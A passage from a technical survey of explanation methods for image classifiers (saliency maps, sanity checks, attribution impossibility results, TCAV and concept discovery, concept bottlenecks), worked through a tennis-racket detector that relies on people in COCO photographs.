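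Changing the baseline can reverse the ranking. Suppose the baseline is COCO as a whole, where 54% of photographs contain a person and 3% contain a racket. Because people are common in this baseline, the person's value falls to 0.4 × (1 − 0.54), or about 0.18, while a faint racket still gets about 0.29. The racket now ranks first in all 100 photographs, although the model has not changed. Both sets of values are correct, since one compares the photograph with an empty scene and the other with an average one, but coloured maps are seldom labelled with the baseline used.

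### A map that points away from the person

Plumb and colleagues used the real racket detector to show how a map can mislead. Their gradient map for a photograph of a player with a racket might lead someone to conclude that the model was not relying on the player. But when they edited the player out of the photograph, the model missed the racket, and when they removed only the racket, the model still detected one. So in this photograph the detection depended on the player, and the racket was neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

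A likely reason is that the gradient measures the effect of tiny changes. Slightly darkening one pixel of a player's shirt doesn't make her harder to recognize, so the score may hardly change, whereas taking her out of the picture removes the whole cue. The gradient was correct for individual pixels, and the mistake was to use it to judge whether the classifier relies on people. Plumb and colleagues chose this photograph to illustrate a danger, so it doesn't show how often gradient maps mislead.

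### Where, but not what

Even a map that highlights the right place doesn't show which feature the model used there. Suppose the brightest area is where the player's hand meets the racket. The model might be using the handle, the fingers, the angle of the wrist, or the combination of all three. Coarse maps make it harder to tell. One Grad-CAM cell covers about 2% of the photograph, as much as the entire racket in the earlier example, so the hand and the handle will often share a cell. LIME has the same problem when one segment contains both.

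Delzer and Bender trained a classifier to recognize smiles in photographs with a watermark that was usually bolder when the person was smiling. Their maps clearly show that the model relies on the watermark, because nothing else of interest is in the bottom right corner, where the watermark appears. They point out that maps are much harder to interpret when concepts overlap, particularly when each covers the whole picture, like a colour cast and a background texture. If the map highlights a patch of background, either could be the reason. Comparing the map with a second one for a named concept, as Shukla does, narrows the possibilities, but someone has to think of the concept.

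A map also can't mark an absent object, because the object has no pixels to colour. When the real detector misses a racket lying on a bench, the reason may be that nobody is in view. With COCO as the baseline, the illustrative model gives the missing person a value of −0.22. A table can list that number, but a map can only show it by spreading it over the background.

### Maps of networks with random weights

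A more basic objection is that some maps barely depend on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed that several popular methods produce pictures much like those of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. An outline of a racket looks like a sensible explanation of the label "tennis racket", so a viewer cannot detect the problem by looking at the map.

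They tested this in two ways. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting nearest the output and ending nearest the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original map. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorized over 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

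Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave maps that hardly changed even when every weight was random. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. Integrated gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after many layers had been given random weights, but their pattern of positive and negative values lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers changed. The outline remains because the method multiplies by the pixel values, so the map partly reproduces the image. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the tested methods as fully passing.

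Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of images may have determined the outcome. If a photograph contains only one centred object, even a random network may respond mostly to that object, and its map will resemble the trained network's map for reasons unrelated to the method. They therefore built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image showed two pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for the random one, so it passed the test, as did the plain gradient.

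The choice of task can't be the whole explanation, because the plain gradient maps changed on the original photographs and guided backpropagation's did not. But a method that drew fresh random noise for every network would also pass the check. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) therefore treats the check as a necessary condition. Yona and Greenfeld agree, but doubt that it can rank the methods that pass. For the racket detector, their work suggests testing a method on photographs where the player and the racket are far apart, since a map of a lone racket will look reasonable whatever the network has learned.

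### Models whose reasoning is known

Testing whether a map highlights the right objects requires a model whose reasoning is already known. A map for "baseball bat" that highlights the bat may be wrong, because the model may be using the batter instead. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2021) gives this example, with a model that infers the bat from the batter and a glove.

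They made small black images that could contain a letter, a large box and a small box, and labelled them by a rule, such as "1 if both boxes are present, otherwise 0". They trained a network on every combination of objects and checked that it followed the rule on new images of each kind. They then measured what share of a map's total importance fell on the objects the rule used, and counted anything above half as a success.

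When the rule depended on a single object, most methods scored above half on average, though every method gave the relevant object less importance when irrelevant ones were also present. All methods did worse when the rule involved several objects. With one exception, no method succeeded on every kind of image for any of these rules. Integrated gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted almost every object under every rule, so its maps couldn't show which rule the network had learned. Scores were lower still when the backgrounds were photographs of baseball stadiums. So if a map of a tennis photograph highlights both the player and the racket, that is weak evidence that the detector uses both.

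The plain gradient was among the weakest methods here, although it passed the sanity checks. The scoring may be unfair to it, because a gradient can be large on an empty black pixel where a box might appear, and importance on the background lowers the share that falls on the right object. This defence does not apply to integrated gradients, whose misplaced importance lay on irrelevant objects. The images of letters and boxes are much simpler than photographs, but Kim and colleagues think this simplicity makes the results optimistic, and the drop with stadium backgrounds supports them.

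### What no map of a certain kind can show

The mathematical objections are more general. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider methods with two properties that people often cite as advantages. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the average score of the baseline:

Σⱼ φⱼ = *f*(*x*) − E[*f*(*X*)], with *X* drawn from the baseline

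An attribution method is linear if, whenever a model only adds up separate effects of its features, the method gives each feature the value it would get in a model with only that feature's effect. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

Suppose a user looks at such a value and decides whether the model's score responds to changes in that feature near this photograph. Sensitivity is the probability of answering "yes" for models that do respond, and specificity is the probability of answering "no" for models that don't, each taken for the worst case among the models. The theorem states that

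specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin without looking at the map achieves equality. For any behaviour near the photograph and any attribution value, the proof constructs a model that has both. This is possible because a complete and linear method also depends on what the model does far from the photograph, near the baseline, and adjusting the model there can produce any value. The construction requires only that the class of models include simple piecewise linear functions, which neural networks can represent.

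Two invented detectors illustrate the problem. One adds 0.3 to its score for a racket and 0.3 for a person, while for the other, either object is enough.

| | Adding detector | Either-suffices detector |
|---|---|---|
| Score with racket only | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Score with person only | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Score with both | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Shapley values (racket, person) | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3 |
| Label after removing the person from Both | no racket | racket |

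For a photograph with both objects, the maps are identical, but removing the person changes the label in one detector and not in the other. Single removals made the either-suffices detector look as if it relied on nothing, whereas Shapley values show that the person has some influence. They don't show what would happen without her. A person can also influence the score and still have a Shapley value of 0. If she raised the score by 0.4 when there was no racket and lowered it by 0.4 when there was one, the two effects would cancel.

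The theorem concerns the worst case among a great many possible models, so it does not imply that every such map is wrong. Training might favour models for which maps are informative. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and compared the attributions with what happened when they varied one feature at a time. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in nearly every case. On data in tables, gradients and LIME sometimes did much better, and for small enough changes the gradient is provably reliable. On images, all the methods were close to guessing. But each feature in the image tests was a single pixel, which the researchers varied by up to a tenth of its range. Few people look at a map to learn about one pixel, and the experiment does not show how well maps do with something as large as a player, although the theorem also extends to groups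 of features.

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times on suitably altered inputs. In their example, a user wants to know whether a 5% change in any of ten pixels would alter the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect such a dependence more than 90% of the time, with no false positives. Measuring a flip rate follows the same principle with one large edit per photograph, and it takes far fewer runs because the question is narrower.

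*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) establishes a different limit, with a computer-checked proof. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" here means that every feature is ranked above or below every other. The proof assumes only that equally good models can rank the features differently. Suppose that two training runs on COCO, where rackets and people are strongly correlated, produce equally accurate detectors, but one depends more on the racket and the other more on the person. Rankings faithful to each detector would differ, so they wouldn't be stable. A single ranking used for both would either misdescribe one detector or leave the two features tied. A ranking can still describe one particular detector, but a map made for that detector may not apply after retraining.

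### From many maps to a pattern

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) sorts the maps of many photographs into groups, so a person can examine a few groups instead of every map. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced it in 2019, and their best-known finding was that one classifier recognized horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture.

SpRAy usually starts from maps made by layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score backwards through the network and divides it up at every layer:

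*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ ( *z*ᵢⱼ / Σᵢ′ *z*ᵢ′ⱼ ) · *R*ⱼ

Here *z*ᵢⱼ is what activation *i* contributed to activation *j* in the next layer, and *R*ⱼ is the share of the score that *j* has received. Each activation hands its share back to its contributors in proportion, and the total stays the same down to the pixels. SpRAy then proceeds as follows:

1. It measures the similarity of every pair of maps, for example by *s*ᵢⱼ = exp(−‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖² / 2σ²), where *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ are the two maps as lists of numbers and σ is a constant that sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. It may keep only each map's nearest neighbours.
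2. It treats the similarities as a network of links, with a matrix *S*, and computes *L* = *I* − *D*⁻¹*S*, where *I* is the identity matrix and *D* contains each map's total similarity to the others.
3. It takes the *k* eigenvectors of *L* with the smallest eigenvalues. These give every map *k* coordinates, in which maps that have strong links lie close together.
4. A clustering algorithm, or a person looking at a two-dimensional plot, divides the maps into groups, and someone examines each group to decide what its members have in common.

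Ideally, the racket detector's photographs would fall into one group in which the player matters and another in which only the racket does. But the similarity in step 1 compares the maps position by position. This suits a copyright tag, which is always in the same corner, but works less well for tennis players, who can be anywhere in the frame. An alternative is to use importance values from a deeper layer, where position matters less and a particular activation may stand for people wherever they appear. People can't view these values as a picture, so they have to judge the groups by the photographs in them.

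Delzer and Bender tested how well SpRAy recovers groups when the misleading feature is known. They used nine versions of five datasets, most with 1,000 images and only ten in each of the smallest groups. SpRAy produced a full set of usable labels for five of the nine. It was nearly perfect on the synthetic Square images, where the misleading feature is the brightness of the background. On one version of the smile photographs, it put 30 images into a group with ten true members, and only six of the 30 belonged there. On photographs of people with blond and other hair, where the misleading feature was gender, it produced nothing usable.

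SpRAy's poor grouping made repairs less effective. On those smile photographs, one correction method raised accuracy, averaged over the groups, from 51.3% to 68.7% with the true group labels, but only to 57.0% with SpRAy's labels.

Some of the failures may have been correct findings. SpRAy often grouped the hair photographs by background colour. In tissue images from two hospitals, it picked out those with a black bar across them and missed the difference in tint that the researchers were looking for. Background colour and the black bar may have correlated with the label by chance, and the classifier may have relied on them. The method is meant to find such patterns, which nobody had thought of. Delzer and Bender couldn't check whether the classifier relied on these features because they had no labels for them.

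A more serious weakness is how much the method depends on human judgement. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so the researchers drew the boundaries by hand on plots of the maps. They had to try many settings, and the best layer to take the maps from varied with the dataset. Clearer maps did not reliably lead to better groups, and sometimes led to worse ones. The researchers also knew which feature they were trying to find, and they doubt that someone who didn't know would have found the same groups. The racket photographs in COCO would be a hard case because only about one in a hundred has no person in it, compared with one in fifty for the smallest groups in most of the researchers' datasets.

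## What does a concept-based explanation show?

A concept-based explanation starts from a named concept, such as "person", so the user doesn't have to guess what a bright patch on an attribution map represents. The user still has to check whether the concept vector, a direction in the network's activations, represents people, and work out what the resulting number measures.

### From photographs of people to a percentage

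The best-known method is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. For the racket detector it would work as follows:

1. Collect photographs of people, and random photographs without people for comparison. They needn't come from the training data.
2. Run them all through the network and record the activations *a*(*x*) at one chosen layer.
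3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. Its boundary is a flat surface, and the concept vector *v* is the direction perpendicular to that surface, pointing towards the people and scaled to length 1.
4. For every racket photograph, calculate how fast the racket score rises as the activations move along *v*. This is the directional derivative

*S*(*x*) = lim(ε→0) [ *g*(*a*(*x*) + ε*v*) − *g*(*a*(*x*)) ] / ε = ∇*g*(*a*(*x*)) · *v*

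where *g* is the rest of the network, from the chosen layer up to the racket score before σ.

5. Report the share of racket photographs for which the derivative is positive:

TCAV score = |{*x* ∈ *X* : *S*(*x*) > 0}| / |*X*|

where *X* is the set of racket photographs.

6. Repeat the procedure with new random photographs, typically 500 times, and test whether the scores differ consistently from 0.5.

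The last step, the significance test, is necessary because any two sets of photographs produce a vector, even random ones. In a test on zebras, a "dotted" vector scored high at one layer but failed the significance test. Many later users compare a concept's scores directly with the scores of vectors made from random photographs.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues found that "red" mattered for fire engines and "striped" for zebras. Their dumbbell result is the closest to the racket case. Using only 30 photographs per concept from a search engine, they found that "arms" mattered more for "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried, presumably because photographs of dumbbells often include the arm lifting one.

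The choice of layer affects which TCAV scores are possible. In ResNet18's last layer, the racket score before σ is *w* · *h*(*x*) + *b*, so its gradient is *w* for every photograph and the derivative along *v* is always *w* · *v*. The TCAV score there can only be 0% or 100%. Intermediate scores require an earlier layer, where the gradient varies between photographs.

### The direction of an effect and its size

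The illustrative model has two activations, the clarity of the racket and the presence of a person. If the concept vector points exactly along the second, the derivative is the person's weight in the formula, which is 0.4 for every photograph. All the derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score for "person" is 100%. Changing the weight gives these results for the 100 Both images:

| Weight of the person | Derivative | TCAV score | Labels that change when the person is removed |
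|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 100% | 63 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 100% | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| −0.4 | −0.4 | 0% | 37 |

With a weight of 0.01, removing the person lowers a score of 0.61 to 0.60 or a score of 0.31 to 0.30, and neither change crosses the threshold. The TCAV score is still 100%, because it measures how often the effect is positive, not how large it is. A score of 100% therefore doesn't mean that the concept is very important. A score of 0% is ambiguous too, since the presence of a person could have no effect on the racket score or could strongly lower it.

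Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues point out that one could use the size of the derivatives instead of the sign. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) defines magnitude TCAV as the average derivative over the photographs that the model assigns to the class. This measure would distinguish a derivative of 0.4 from one of 0.01. It still wouldn't predict when the label changes, because the derivative is 0.4 for both clear and faint rackets and the label changes only for the faint ones. Like the pixel gradient, it also misses saturated effects, such as the person's effect in the either-suffices detector when a racket is also present.

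Counting signs also makes the score unstable when an effect is weak. Suppose the estimated vector tilts slightly away from the racket, with −0.02 in the racket direction and almost 1 in the person direction. The derivative for the detector with a weight of 0.01 becomes 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01, and its TCAV score drops from 100% to 0%. The same tilt leaves the original detector at 100%. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, show that for a concept with no real influence, collecting more photographs doesn't cure this. The vector itself settles down, but the sign of a derivative near zero remains a coin toss. They replace each yes-or-no vote with a gradual one:

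α-TCAV score = average of Φ(α · *S*(*x*))

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero, and α sets its steepness. With α = 5, the detector with a weight of 0.4 would score 98% and the one with a weight of 0.01 would score 52%.

Schnoor and colleagues derive two values of α. One matches the average of the usual procedure, which splits the photographs among several vectors, but requires training only one vector and has no more variance. The other turns the score into a probability that the concept's influence is positive. This probability measures confidence in the direction of the effect, not its size, so with enough photographs it should approach 100% even for a weight of 0.01.

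### Does the vector stand for people?

A linear classifier can separate photographs with people from photographs without them by using anything that differs between the two sets. Suppose someone uses the 100 Both images as examples of people and the Neither images for comparison, and takes the difference between their average activations as the vector, a common alternative to training a classifier. The people in the Both images all have rackets, whose average clarity is 0.41, so the vector points 0.41 units towards "racket" for every unit towards "person". If a detector ignores people and its score is just the clarity of the racket, the derivative of that score along the vector, scaled to length 1, is 0.38 for every photograph. The detector's TCAV score for "person" is therefore 100%, and its derivative is close to the 0.4 of the detector that does rely on people.

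An ordinary concept classifier can tell the two sets apart accurately while depending heavily on features that merely accompany the concept. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows this using vectors deliberately trained to detect such features. *ICON decomposition* (2026) explains that, as a result, a concept's TCAV score includes the contributions of other concepts correlated with it.

Delzer and Bender recommend taking all the example photographs from one class. For the racket detector, this would mean comparing Just Person with Neither, so that no photograph contains a racket. The vector in the illustrative model would then point exactly in the "person" direction. With real photographs, it could still partly represent pavements, furniture or anything else that often appears with people. To inspect a vector, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues suggest sorting other pictures by their similarity to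 it. When they sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes came first, which suggests that the vector partly represented suits.

*Explaining Explainability* (2024) identifies two further problems. Vectors for the same concept at different layers may have different effects, so the layers can give conflicting explanations. A vector can also depend on where the concept appeared in the pictures used to make it. For example, a "person" vector made from centred portraits might respond poorly to a player at the edge of a court. *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (Nicolson, 2024), a thesis that covers the same three properties, recommends making vectors at several layers, checking how similar the vectors of related concepts are, and plotting which positions each vector responds to.

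The choice of probe dataset, the set of example photographs, matters even when both options are large and carefully labelled. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) used two public collections, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain the same ResNet18 scene classifier. From each collection, they made one vector for each of 32 concepts. The vectors detected their concepts well, but the two vectors for the same concept, such as "box" or "rock", pointed in almost unrelated directions. Their cosine similarity averaged below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

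Other concept-based methods were no more stable. One of them fits a formula that predicts the network's label from the concepts present in each picture. For the label "hockey arena" from the same network, the formula used grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when fitted with ADE20k, but plaything and road when fitted with Pascal. Another method, which names individual units of the network, gave 60 of 123 units very different names depending on the dataset, including one that was "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the datasets' different contents are responsible. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's. They advise using probe photographs that resemble the training data. For the racket detector that means COCO, where rackets and people almost always appear together, which makes the entanglement harder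 to avoid.

They also found that many concepts are harder for a network to detect than the labels they are supposed to explain. The explanation for "bathroom" consisted of toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, each of which was harder for a classifier to recognize than a bathroom, so it is doubtful that the network recognizes bathrooms by first recognizing bathtubs. It is more plausible that the network uses "person" to recognize "racket", because people are common in COCO and the network has a label for them.

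### Tests with a known answer

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues tested TCAV on pictures of cabs, cucumbers and zebras with captions printed on them. They trained four networks on captions of varying reliability, then removed the captions and tested how accurately each network classified the pictures. TCAV scores for the image and the caption closely matched these results. But a caption and a cucumber are easy to tell apart, and in this test the researchers could make a separate vector for each.

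Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave TCAV a harder test in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*. They trained 16 classifiers, each to detect one of four features of skin lesions, such as blood vessels or pigmentation. They paired the training images so that other features differed little between images with and without the target feature. TCAV passed if, in at least six of eight settings, it gave the right feature the highest score and that score was significantly above those for random vectors. It passed for 11 of the 16 classifiers. A counterfactual method that used a diffusion model to vary one feature at a time identified the right feature for all 16.

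The comparison somewhat favours the counterfactual method, because the model that labelled the images for these classifiers also labelled the images used to train the generator. The counterfactual method still passed for all 12 classifiers, covering three of the features, when a separately trained model supplied the labels, but the researchers didn't run TCAV on those. TCAV's instability is harder to attribute to the design of the comparison. Its results for the concepts had an average correlation of 0.32 between networks that differed only in their random starting point, compared with 0.88 for the counterfactual method. With a widely used software version of TCAV, 95.8% of the scores were exactly 0 or 1, so they gave almost no information about which concepts mattered more.

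### Concepts that nobody listed

TCAV can test only the concepts a user thinks of. If the racket detector also relies on the white lines of a tennis court, a user who doesn't test "white lines" won't discover this with TCAV. Concept discovery methods instead search the activations for recurring patterns, which the user can name afterward.

ACE, an early method, cuts the photographs of one class into segments of several sizes, runs each segment through the network, and groups segments with similar activations. One group might contain racket strings and another might contain arms. ICE replaces the grouping with a factorization. It arranges the activations in a table *H* with no negative numbers and approximates it as

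*H* ≈ *U* · *V*, with no negative entries in *U* or *V*

Each row of *V* is a concept vector, and *U* lists how much of each concept is in each part of each picture. CRAFT repeats the factorization at earlier layers to split concepts into smaller ones. MCD represents a concept by several directions instead of a single vector.

Sparse autoencoders, which researchers first used widely on language models, now serve the same purpose for vision models. An autoencoder is a small network trained to reproduce its input. A typical sparse version computes

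*z* = max(0, *W*₁*h* + *b*₁), *ĥ* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂

and training minimizes ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σₖ |*z*ₖ|. The list *z* is usually much longer than the representation *h*, but the penalty with weight λ keeps most of its entries at zero, so only a few describe any one photograph. Each column of *W*₂ is a candidate concept vector. To name it, someone looks at the photographs for which its entry in *z* is largest.

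Naming a concept requires some of the guesswork that TCAV avoided. If the top photographs for one entry all show players in mid-swing, the concept might be "person", "raised arm" or "tennis". Rackets and people occur together so often in COCO that a method that finds recurring patterns could easily put both into one concept. An explanation that used this concept couldn't separate reliance on the player from reliance on the racket.

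### Do the concepts account for the score?

A set of discovered concepts can look sensible and still leave out most of what the network computes. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, test this by trying to reconstruct the network's output from the explanation alone. Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), predicts the score of label *i* as

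*ŷ*ᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ · *P*ₖ(*h*)

where *P*ₖ(*h*) is how strongly concept *k* is present and αᵢₖ is its stated importance for that label. They keep the formula this simple because it should match the sum that a reader does mentally when connecting the concepts to the prediction. SURF then compares the reconstructed scores and probabilities with the real ones, for every label.

In the illustrative model, the explanation "clarity of the racket times 1, plus person times 0.4" reproduces every score the model gives exactly. An explanation with an importance of 0.01 for the person would be wrong by 0.39 for every photograph with a person in it. A TCAV score of 100% can't be tested this way, because it doesn't measure how much the concept adds to the model's score.

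Kumar and Ahuja first checked the measures. The weights of a network's final layer are a perfectly faithful explanation of that layer, so replacing them with random numbers should worsen a measure's result. One earlier measure still gave a perfect result when the importances were random, because it never used them. Another measure's predictions matched the network's top label for 9% of the pictures with the perfect explanation and 98% with a completely random one. That measure included a trainable network, which could learn the labels without the concepts.

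They then measured seven discovery methods with five concepts per label. For a ResNet-50 that recognizes objects, the results included:

| Method | Agreement with the network's top label | Share of probability on the wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 |
| HU-MCD, a variant of MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 |

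Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. They suggest this is partly because most methods find the concepts for a label using only pictures with that label, so the concepts describe other pictures badly. Adding concepts steadily improved MCD and HU-MCD but barely helped several of the other methods. People can also use only a limited number of concepts. In an experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues, participants recognized 72% of the relevant concepts in a picture when the explanation had 8 concepts and 57% when it had 32.

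Requiring accuracy on every label is stricter than some users need. Someone who asks only about rackets needs only the racket score to be right and could apply the same formula to it alone. A good result also wouldn't show that the concepts are meaningful to people. The final-layer weights that served as the perfect explanation are 2,048 unnamed numbers per label in a ResNet-50. SURF also applies only to the final layer, where the score is a weighted sum.

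### Models that predict through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model avoids the reconstruction problem by making the concepts part of the calculation. The first stage turns the picture into a list of concept scores, and a simple second stage, usually a weighted sum, turns those scores into a label. A racket detector built this way might give "strings" a weight of 2 and "person" a weight of 0.8, and anyone could see from the formula that it relies on people. However, the formula explains only this new model, not the ResNet18 that somebody has already trained.

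*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) gives two reasons why deleting an unwanted concept that an explanation reveals isn't enough. The remaining concepts may carry the same information, as "hand" or "white clothing" would if "person" were deleted. And a model that depended heavily on the deleted concept may never have learned to use the relevant ones.

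Their method, CBDebug, uses the unwanted concept to rebalance the training data. It records how strongly the concept is present in each picture, then trains a classifier to distinguish the real combinations of concept and label from combinations made by shuffling the labels. If η is the estimated probability that a combination came from the shuffled set, the picture receives the weight

*u* = η / (1 − η)

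Combinations that occur less often than they would by chance get large weights. With the COCO numbers, a photograph of a racket without a person would get a weight of about 46, and one with both would get about 0.55. Large weights on a few pictures can make training erratic, so CBDebug also alters some of the common pictures. It mixes in images of the unwanted concept but keeps the label the same, which weakens the connection between the concept and the label.

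Six people used the method on Waterbirds, a dataset in which water birds mostly appear in front of water and land birds in front of land. They marked the concepts that looked spurious, and the researchers measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background:

| | Model with text concepts | Model with image-patch concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8% | 71.9% |
| Concepts deleted | 13.9% | 74.4% |
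| Deleted, then ordinary retraining | 33.2% | 72.5% |
| CBDebug | 51.9% | 79.4% |

Ordinary retraining of the text model replaced the deleted concepts with new background concepts, such as "water" and "bamboo". CBDebug's gains are large but uneven. For the text model, the standard deviation across sessions was 16 points, and reweighting without altered pictures did slightly better, at 55.6%.

### The smallest sets of concepts that decide a label

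The concept methods described so far treat each concept separately. This fails for the either-suffices detector, where removing one object at a time changes nothing. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) looks for sets of concepts instead. An abductive explanation is a smallest set of concepts that is enough to keep the label when the program erases all the others. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set whose erasure changes the label. "Smallest" means that every concept in the set is needed, so a photograph can have several explanations of each type.

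| Detector and photograph | Abductive | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| Original, clear racket and person | {racket} | {racket} |
| Original, faint racket and person | {racket, person} | {racket}, {person} |
| Either-suffices, racket and person | {racket}, {person} | {racket, person} |

The method describes a behaviour, such as "correctly detects a racket", by counting how many photographs have each explanation. For the original detector, {person} is a contrastive explanation in 63 of the 100 Both images, which is the flip rate. The abductive explanations show that the racket alone is enough for detection in the other 37.

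On a real network, the method works as follows:

1. It makes a vector for each concept from words instead of photographs. CLIP, a network trained on pictures with captions, represents both in the same space, so the average representation of several captions that mention people can serve as the "person" vector.
2. It learns a linear conversion between the classifier's representations and CLIP's, in both directions.
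3. It erases a set of concepts by changing the representation until its strength along their vectors is zero, while altering the rest as little as possible. The researchers compared three ways of doing this.
4. It converts the result back, runs the classifier's last layer, and checks the label.
5. It repeats this for many sets, tries each explanation found for one photograph on the others, and counts.

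With 300 concepts, there are too many sets to try them all, so the program assumes that restoring an erased concept never moves the label away from the original one. Canizales and colleagues report evidence for this assumption in their models, but a negative pattern would break it. For example, a model might label a photograph with a tie and a cat "no tie" because of the cat. Erasing both concepts leaves the label at "no tie", but then restoring only the tie changes it. Because the program assumes this change can't happen, it would treat no concept as necessary to keep the label and would omit the cat from the abductive explanation.

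They applied the method to five classifiers of everyday objects and satellite images. A single photograph could have hundreds or thousands of explanations, but for most of the behaviours studied, ten or fewer covered every photograph. Sets of one or two concepts covered more photographs than larger sets. They used an AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, to judge which concepts were relevant to each label. Most of the classifiers' explanations contained mainly relevant concepts, but a substantial share mixed relevant and irrelevant ones, such as water in explanations for ships.

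Some of the irrelevant concepts are hard to take literally. The five explanations that covered the most satellite photographs of farmland included {fairy} and {coal}, and one of the top explanations for ships combined boat, wreck and sea with sausage. The direction named "fairy" must coincide with something else in the farmland pictures. Erasing or keeping that direction affects the label, which shows that the classifier uses it but not that its name is right. The researchers raise a similar doubt about VGG19, which had the most irrelevant concepts, possibly because of the conversion to and from CLIP.

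### Removing "person" from a representation

SPIRE, the method behind the 63% flip rate, needs an outline of every person it covers up. Plumb and colleagues also built a version, SPIRE-R, for datasets that record only whether a photograph contains a person. SPIRE-R edits the 512 activations instead of the pixels.

As in TCAV, a linear classifier learns to detect people from the representation *r*. It estimates the probability of a person as σ(*w*ₚ · *r* + *b*ₚ). To remove the person, the program repeats the step

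*r* ← *r* − 0.1 · *w*ₚ

until that probability falls to 0.0001. To add a person, it takes steps in the opposite direction until the probability reaches 0.9999. The racket score before σ changes by −0.1 · (*w* · *w*ₚ) at each removal step, so its direction depends on the same product that fixes the TCAV score at the last layer. The difference is that SPIRE-R moves a definite distance, far enough to reverse the person classifier's verdict, and can therefore change a label.

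Plumb and colleagues used these edits to repair the racket detector. They retrained its final layer on original and edited representations together, and compared the outcome with a repair based on grey boxes. The figures are averages over eight trials:

| | Grey boxes | Edited representations |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision when people are no guide to rackets (79.9 before repair) | 80.5 | 81.0 |
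| Change in the gap between Both and Just Racket | −31.3% | −9.1% |
| Change in the gap between Neither and Just Person | −27.3% | −44.9% |

The gains in average precision, which summarizes accuracy over all thresholds, are smaller than their variation between trials. The changes in the gaps are larger. Editing representations reduced false detections more in photographs of people, while grey boxes helped more with detecting rackets that nobody is holding.

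The result on lone rackets may be weaker because the edit removes only the most obvious signal. The edit always reverses one linear classifier's prediction, but other traces of the person may remain in the 512 numbers, as Plumb and colleagues acknowledge. It may also remove too much. Since 99% of COCO's racket photographs contain a person, the person classifier may treat a racket as evidence of a person, and subtracting *w*ₚ could then erase part of the racket. People can't see what the edit removed, as they could with a grey box, because it changes the representation rather than the picture.

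## What does an example-based explanation show?

An example-based explanation shows pictures, so it avoids the risk in concept-based explanations of giving a direction in the network the wrong name. For the racket detector, it might show ten tennis photographs and leave the reader to work out what they have in common. These could be the photographs with the highest racket scores, the ones most similar to a given photograph in the network's internal representation, the ones most typical of racket photographs, or the ones that most affected the network during training. The four selections can look much the same, but some of them hardly depend on how the detector works.

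### Top scores, neighbours and prototypes

To find the highest-scoring images, a program runs the detector on a large collection of photographs, sorts them by racket score and displays the first ten. These would probably show players with large, sharply focused rackets.

Nearest neighbours start from one photograph *x*. The program searches the training set for the photograph with the closest representation:

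neighbour(*x*) = the training image *x*′ that minimizes ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x*′)‖

For a player serving, the neighbours would probably be other players serving.

Prototypes are examples that typify a class. One method in the survey by Bodria and colleagues, MMD-critic, chooses a small set of prototypes *p* that together resemble all the photographs *x* of the class. It minimizes

mean *k*(*x*, *x*′) − 2 · mean *k*(*x*, *p*) + mean *k*(*p*, *p*′)

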